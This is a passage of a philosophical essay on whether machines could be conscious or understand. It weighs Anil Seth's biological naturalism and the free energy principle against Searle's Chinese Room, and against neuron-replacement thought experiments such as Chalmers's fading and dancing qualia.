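Metabolism is the set of chemical reactions by which a living thing obtains energy and builds and repairs its parts. Seth cites research by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) that suggests it is more than the brain's power supply. They found that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A spike that looks like a message may therefore also help maintain the cell, and an engineer who copied only the messages would leave out some of the reasons neurons send them.

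This is good evidence that metabolism and signalling are hard to separate in a brain, but not that a mind needs both. Humans sweat when they run because their muscles produce heat that the body has to lose, but a robot can run without sweating. To show that consciousness is different, we would need a reason to think that metabolism contributes something to experience itself.

Seth finds such a reason in self-maintenance. A cell continually regenerates its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Biologists call such a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing. A car factory produces cars but not itself, and a computer turns inputs into outputs without rebuilding its own chips. Seth connects self-maintenance to experience in several steps:

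1. The brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its guesses when their predictions fail.
2. It makes similar predictions about the inside of the body, and uses them mainly for control. Blood pressure rises briefly when someone stands up, for example, which prevents fainting.
3. Emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how this control of the body is going.
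4. The work of staying alive continues all the way down to single cells, so there is no level at which the brain's predictions become independent of its living material.

The free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, offers a mathematical link between these steps. Let *p*(*o*) be the probability that an organism's model of the world gives to a sensory signal *o*. The signal's *surprisal* is −log *p*(*o*), so improbable signals have a high surprisal. The *free energy* is

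*F* = −log *p*(*o*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the organism's current guess about the signal's cause is from the best guess its model allows. *D* is never negative, so *F* is never less than the surprisal. Suppose the model gives a signal of overheating a probability of 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, its surprisal is 3. If *D* is 1, the free energy is 4. The organism can reduce it to 3 by improving its guess about why it is hot. It can reduce it further by moving into the shade, where it will receive signals that its model considers more probable.

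An organism that keeps surprisal low over time stays within the narrow range of conditions in which it can live. Seth therefore suggests that perceiving the world and staying alive may be the same kind of process at different levels. He admits that researchers still dispute the free energy principle, especially its larger claims and its relation to self-production.

Seth's account plausibly explains why human experience is so concerned with hunger, pain and fear. He describes his claim as the view that we can understand consciousness only in the light of our nature as living systems, and considers it the easiest claim to defend. This doesn't show that only living systems can be conscious. Similarly, an explanation of why fish see as they do would have to mention water, but land animals can see too.

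The theory of prediction also applies beyond organisms. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* thinks that the free energy principle, if correct, makes it more likely that language models are conscious. These models learn by reducing their errors in predicting text, so prediction alone can't distinguish them from brains. Seth also appeals to a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, but that law also applies to laptops. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects more generally that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

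Self-production separates organisms from present-day computers better than prediction does. A simulated cell does not regenerate anything, just as a simulated heart does not pump blood. But if self-production is what matters, carbon is not essential, and a machine that physically rebuilt its own parts might have the relevant causal powers. This would answer the charge that Seth favours a particular material. He would still have to show that a thing must produce itself in order to feel anything, and the evidence so far comes only from creatures that both produce themselves and feel.

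Seth also describes a way to favour brains without giving up the idea that the mind is a computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" in Geoffrey Hinton's sense, because it can outlast any machine it runs on. This requires computers to use energy to correct errors in their 1s and 0s. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they can work this way. If they compute at all, they probably perform "mortal" computations, which can't be separated from the tissue that performs them. Like Daniel Dennett's argument that only neurons may be fast enough for intelligence, this argument is about a practical advantage of brains. It makes copying a mind onto a computer look difficult, but it doesn't show that a computer working in some other way would have no mind.

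### Could natural selection favour understanding?

The evolutionary objection about zombies applies to understanding too, because Searle allows that something could behave exactly like a Chinese speaker and understand nothing. In that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, natural selection could not have favoured creatures that understand over creatures that only behave as if they do.

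That would be true if both kinds of creature had existed and competed on equal terms. But natural selection can only act on variations that actually occur, and our ancestors may have competed with creatures that neither understood nor behaved as if they did. In that case, understanding could have spread because it produced useful behaviour, even if something else would have worked as well, just as bird and bat wings are built differently but both allow flight. Searle can give this answer because he holds that our mental states cause our behaviour.

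Two creatures that behave alike can differ in how much food they need. If the process that produces understanding uses less energy than a mechanism that only imitates its results, natural selection can favour it even though both produce the same behaviour. Brains use little energy, so this is possible, but nobody has built the imitation and compared its energy use with the brain's.

A defender of Searle might instead say that understanding is a by-product. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, and the thumping noise came with the pumping. Understanding might likewise come with some electrical or chemical process that evolved for another reason. This answers the objection, but it conflicts with Searle's view that people say "hamburger" because they understand the question. If understanding is only a by-product with no effects of its own, it can't cause their answer.

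The evolutionary objection therefore doesn't refute Searle, but his best answers to it assign understanding a function. If understanding helped our ancestors find food and answer one another's questions, we can ask whether another mechanism that served the same function would also produce understanding. We can't learn this from natural selection, because it may never have produced two creatures that behaved alike and differed only in this mechanism. To find out, we would have to change the mechanism in a brain while keeping the behaviour the same.

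## Replacing neurons with chips, one at a time

Nobody can yet replace a person's neurons with chips while keeping her behaviour the same, but philosophers have imagined doing so since at least 1980. Some of them think this thought experiment shows that the material of a brain can't matter to the mind. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had already put a simpler case to Searle, in which a computer simulates a whole brain at once.

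### A brain made of water pipes

In the brain simulator reply, the program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain could consist of many programs running in parallel, as the parts of a brain do. Defenders of the reply asked Searle how the computer's program would differ from the brain's at the level of the synapses. They thought that if he denied that the computer understood the story, he would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker did.

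Searle first remarked that this was an odd reply for supporters of strong AI to make, because they had said that people could study the mind without studying the brain. He is right that they give up this idea when they propose copying the brain in detail. But a program that simulates neurons is still a program, so anyone who thinks that running it would be enough to understand Chinese is defending strong AI as Searle defines it.

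Searle's main answer was the man with the water pipes, which he says reproduce only the "formal shadow" of the firings. That phrase would suit a recording of the brain, which keeps the order of the firings but not their dependence on one another. In a working system of pipes, if one valve had stayed shut, others further along would have stayed shut too, just as one silent neuron can keep its neighbours silent. The pipes therefore share the brain's pattern of causes and effects, although not its chemistry.

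Searle's water-pipe example also relies on different evidence from the original room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. In the original, the evidence is the operator's report that he understands no Chinese. The man at the valves only helps the system to run, so the claim that the pipes understand nothing depends on the intuition that waterworks can't think, which is similar to Leibniz's intuition about his mill. Donald Walter, a brain researcher who commented on Searle's article, compared the man and the pipes to a heating system. Neither the metal strip in a thermostat nor the furnace can keep a room at a steady temperature alone, but the two together can. Searle suggests that the man could memorise the pipes and do all the firings in his imagination. He answered the systems reply in the same way, and both answers rely on the same unsupported principle about parts and wholes.

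According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle in 1991 that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. But Clark thought a machine might understand if it matched the brain's organisation in fine enough detail, a view he called microfunctionalism. This view is probably the best defence of the brain simulator reply. Schank's program could produce some of the answers people give about restaurants without working them out as a brain does.

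Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford made the combination reply, which puts the simulated brain in a robot that behaves exactly like a person. Searle thought people would at first credit this robot with a mind only because of its looks and behaviour, not its simulated brain. He would change his mind about the robot once he learned that a formal program explained everything it did. He believed neurons cause thoughts and doubted that the robot's parts do. A better way to test this doubt is to start with someone who certainly has thoughts and change her brain a little at a time.

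### Chips in the head

Zenon Pylyshyn used a case of this kind in his comment on Searle's article to spell out what he thought Searle's view implied. Integrated circuits gradually replace your brain cells, and each circuit gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the original cell. Pylyshyn wrote that you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Other people would take the sounds for words, but for you they would be noises that the circuits caused you to make. Pylyshyn called Searle's view "rather astonishing".

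Searle's view implies this only if the chips lack the brain's causal powers. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he considers what might happen if they did or didn't. Doctors put silicon chips into the visual cortex of a patient who is going blind, and her sight returns. Her brain continues to deteriorate, so they add more chips until nothing else is left. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

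1. The patient's mental life continues as before, because the chips cause both her thoughts and her behaviour.
2. Her consciousness shrinks to nothing while her behaviour stays the same. At one stage she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice telling the doctors that she sees a red object.
3. Her mental life continues, but she gradually becomes paralysed. She hears the doctors say that she is obviously brain dead, and cannot tell them that they are wrong.

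The third outcome resembles Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which, Searle says, patients are completely paralysed but fully conscious. He concludes from these cases that consciousness and behaviour can exist without each other. He makes the same point by imagining factory robots that are conscious and miserable. Their makers try to design unconscious robots with the same abilities so that the miserable ones can retire, and Searle sees nothing incoherent in the project.

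Searle accepts that the first outcome is logically possible, but he considers it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. This is hard to reconcile with his 1990 article, where he left open whether a machine made of silicon chips could think. He admits that the later claim is empirical but offers no evidence for it. Critics who accuse him of prejudice against silicon could fairly quote this passage, even though he was more open-minded in his earlier articles.

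### Fading qualia

David Chalmers thinks that if chips did the work of neurons, the person's experience would almost certainly stay the same. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that experience is an organisational invariant, meaning that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain, and in the corresponding state, would have exactly the same experiences. The organisation must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks that for a brain the level of neurons is probably enough.

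Chalmers supports the principle with two arguments about qualia, such as how red looks. The fading qualia argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person, with the same fine-grained organisation, would experience nothing.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into such a copy by replacing one neuron at a time, without changing the organisation at any step.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
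4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules in it, would then switch off a whole field of experience.
5. If it faded gradually, someone in the middle of the series would still be conscious but would be badly wrong about what he was experiencing.
6. His reasoning would work as well as it ever did, and a rational conscious being whose reasoning works normally is very unlikely to be so badly wrong about his own experience.
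7. So the supposition in step 1 is very unlikely to be true.

Chalmers imagines a person partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise, which he experiences as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache, which he feels only as a mild twinge. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when people fall asleep, but then their abilities fade too, and they don't usually think that they are wide awake.

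Some people compare this argument to the old puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. Chalmers answers that the puzzle works by ignoring the cases between a heap and a non-heap, whereas his argument is about the intermediate cases and does not assume that a small change can never matter.

Searle's patient can't say that she is going blind, but she knows it, so she isn't badly wrong about her experience. Chalmers objects that there is "no room" in her brain for this knowledge. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she believed that she could see, and Searle would hardly say that the chips were producing new beliefs. Nothing in her head could therefore account for her amazement or her wish to cry out.

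This objection is good if each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaces, but Searle's patient may be in a different situation. Searle supposes that the regions responsible for consciousness are wasting away, while the chips reproduce the inputs and outputs of the nervous system as a whole. The remaining neurons could be doing something new, cut off from the chips that control her speech. Her horror is therefore possible, but only because the internal organisation of her brain has changed, so Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to her. If every chip exactly matched the neuron it replaced, Searle would have to say that her experience faded without her noticing.

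### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's second argument is meant to show that a silicon copy would also have the same kind of experience as the original. It begins with the supposition that the copy sees blue where the person sees red:

1. Consider the stages at which surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so at some point two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences.
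2. These two stages differ only in one small part of the brain, which consists of neurons in the first and chips in the second. Give the person at the first stage those chips as a backup circuit, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.
3. Flipping the switch turns the first stage into the second, so it changes the person's experience, perhaps from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance" before her eyes.
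4. Her brain has the same organisation whichever circuit is in control. She will therefore not say or judge that anything has changed, even if she is paying full attention.
5. It is extremely implausible that a rational person paying full attention could miss such a large change.
6. So the copy almost certainly sees red too.

The argument requires a small circuit. If the switch controlled half the brain, someone could say that flipping it created a new person, who would have nothing to notice. Because the circuit must be small, Chalmers also can't exclude a very slight difference, such as the copy seeing a marginally darker red. But he can use the switch against Searle's second outcome, since flipping it back and forth would make vivid experiences turn faint and vivid again without the patient noticing. He finds this harder to accept than gradual fading, because the change happens at once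 and she is looking straight at it.

### Could anyone fail to notice?

Both arguments depend on the premise that people's beliefs about their experience can't go badly wrong while their brains function normally. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. However, Joe counts as unimpaired only because his brain has the same organisation as a normal one. So far, everyone whose beliefs about experience have proved reliable has had a brain made of neurons, and a sceptic about silicon can doubt that this reliability would survive the surgery. She already distrusts the wholly silicon copy when it describes bright red uniforms. Joe says the same things through the same processing, so she may see little reason to trust him more. Chalmers thinks error is less plausible in Joe's case because Joe is conscious, whereas in an unconscious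 copy there is nobody to be wrong. That would make an error by Joe more remarkable, but it doesn't show that such an error is impossible.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that introspection might well miss the change when someone flips the switch. He sees nothing absurd in a person failing to notice a real difference in experience if the signals travelling from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same. Similarly, a guard watching a screen can't tell that someone has swapped the camera for another that sends an identical picture. A commenter on the post defends Chalmers by pointing out that he never called dancing qualia a contradiction. Schwitzgebel therefore can't refute him just by showing that the scenario is conceivable. But Schwitzgebel also explains why the change would go unnoticed, which makes the scenario less surprising.

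Chalmers imagines having the switch installed in his own head, and he already knows that he would report a constant red. The organisation of his brain would make him say this whether or not his experience changed, so the report is easy to dispute, although he thinks it would be hard to. Searle's proposal for research has a similar problem. He imagines that scientists find a feature of human brains, *x*, whose removal always makes people unconscious and whose return wakes them up. They could then look for *x* in snakes and mites. But to find *x*, they would have to tell when people had lost consciousness, presumably from how they responded. A patient with perfect chips would go on responding without *x*, and nobody could tell whether she had lost consciousness or whether chips could support it without *x*.

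Chalmers also argues that if material made a difference, everyone's experience might already be shifting back and forth, since the molecules in our brains are constantly changing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a brain can exchange one water molecule for another and keep the same chemistry, but replacing a neuron with a chip changes the chemistry. Searle could reasonably say that only a change in chemistry matters.

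Chalmers argues that the principle is plausible and doesn't claim to have proved it. His arguments do show that, if the chips match the neurons exactly, Searle can keep his second outcome only by accepting that people could be thoroughly wrong about their own experience even though nothing had gone wrong with their reasoning. This is strange, and especially awkward for Searle because he appeals to the first-person point of view, but it isn't absurd.

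### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

The chip in Chalmers's first step needs tiny devices to convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form, and others to turn its results back into electricity and chemicals. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the chemicals between them. Chemistry then remains only at the edges of the silicon region, where chips meet neurons or the rest of the body. If other cells also affect the brain's processing, surgeons would have to replace those too.

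In 2025, Anil Seth revived doubts that a chip could match a neuron, citing Rosa Cao's point about nitric oxide. Others suspect it couldn't because no computer can calculate what a neuron does. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for that. He adds that the principle covers only systems with the brain's organisation, so it would still be true if silicon couldn't have that organisation.

This answer preserves Chalmers's principle but allows biology to matter a great deal in practice. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with our laws of nature making consciousness impossible without neurons. Those laws might prevent any other material from having the right organisation. Someone could favour brains for this reason without being arbitrary, since engineers can test whether a chip responds as a neuron does. But this reason would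 not help defend Searle's second outcome, because there the chips respond correctly and the patient loses consciousness anyway.

### Would the patient still mean what she says?

Chalmers's arguments are about experience, but Pylyshyn's example is about meaning. If the patient gradually stopped meaning anything by her words, she might not be mistaken about it, because her beliefs could disappear along with the meaning. Chalmers treats Joe's claims as expressing beliefs because they play the part of beliefs in Joe's behaviour and reasoning. Searle rejects that account of belief, so he could say that Joe's words, such as his claim that the uniforms are bright red, gradually stop expressing any belief, true or false.

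The patient's state halfway through the operation is still hard to imagine. People who half understand a language miss some words and misread some sentences, but this patient can follow the story of the burnt hamburger, explain why the man stormed out, and correct anyone who gets it wrong. If she only half understands the story, her behaviour will never show which part she no longer understands.

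On causal theories of meaning, she would understand as much as before. Her word "hamburger" would still be connected to hamburgers in the same way, and she would have the same history of learning, which also matters on Fred Dretske's theory. On his theory, the states of an identical silicon brain built in a factory would mean nothing at first, like Swampman's, because it would lack that history. Dretske could therefore accept that meaning survives gradual replacement but deny that a newly made copy has any.

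Because Searle ties meaning to consciousness, Chalmers's conclusion is more damaging to him than to someone who separates the two. If every experience survives the operation, the patient still has the experience of understanding the story. If Searle accepted this, he would have little reason to say that she had stopped understanding English.

### When the operator runs every neuron

Even if the patient woke up with a silicon brain and an intact mind, Searle would not have to withdraw his claim that programs are insufficient for understanding. Chips have physical powers of their own, and she might understand English because of those powers rather than because of any program. He would only have to admit that he had been wrong to call a working silicon brain empirically absurd. In a 1990 passage that appears in MIT course notes, he warned readers not to think the dispute was about the physics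 of silicon chips.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that removes this defence. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons install a remotely controlled artificial neuron beside it. Each time Otto's other neurons stimulate the device, a light goes on in the Chinese room. The operator then works valves and switches according to a program, and a radio signal makes the device release the right neurotransmitters. Neither man knows about the other's role. As the disease spreads, the operator takes over more and more neurons. The question is whether Otto will notice, and if so when and why.

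Suppose that Otto speaks Chinese and the operator doesn't. The operator's ignorance is no evidence that Otto doesn't understand Chinese when the operator controls only one of his neurons, and the operator is no more ignorant when he controls them all. Searle could answer that Otto had billions of working neurons at the start and has none at the end. But then Searle's reason for denying that Otto understands is the missing neurons rather than the operator's ignorance, and the Chinese Room was supposed to refute strong AI without relying on any fact about brains.

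Searle could also point out that the operator now does all the work himself. This helps his argument only if any understanding must belong to whoever does the work, and defenders of the systems reply deny that.

Chalmers reaches a similar case by a different route. He replaces the neurons with tiny people, then has people take over each other's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He thinks the system as a whole will have the original experiences if the records still depend on one another as the neurons did. On his view, the last person won't have those experiences, because that person is only a "causal facilitator" who helps one record affect the next.

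Speed is an obvious difficulty. As long as Otto has any living neurons left, the operator would have to look up rules impossibly fast to keep pace with them. Chalmers suggests comparing the slow system with a speeded-up version of itself, and says it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what the system experienced. That seems right for anyone who accepts his principle. But someone who thinks, like Seth, that minds depend on precise timing can reject the step from the fast operator to the slow one.

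If Otto's mind did survive, silicon could not explain why. The operator's brain has causal powers, but these produce his own thoughts, and Otto's thoughts would depend only on the pattern of steps the operator carries out. Whether this would refute Searle depends on what "sufficient" means. Chalmers claims that the right organisation guarantees experience under the laws of nature, but not as a matter of logic. His principle would therefore be much like Michael Shaffer's extra law of nature linking syntax to meaning. Searle could still say that running a program is different from understanding, but he could no longer say that a machine running a simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain understands nothing, provided that the machine's parts affected one another as her neurons do.
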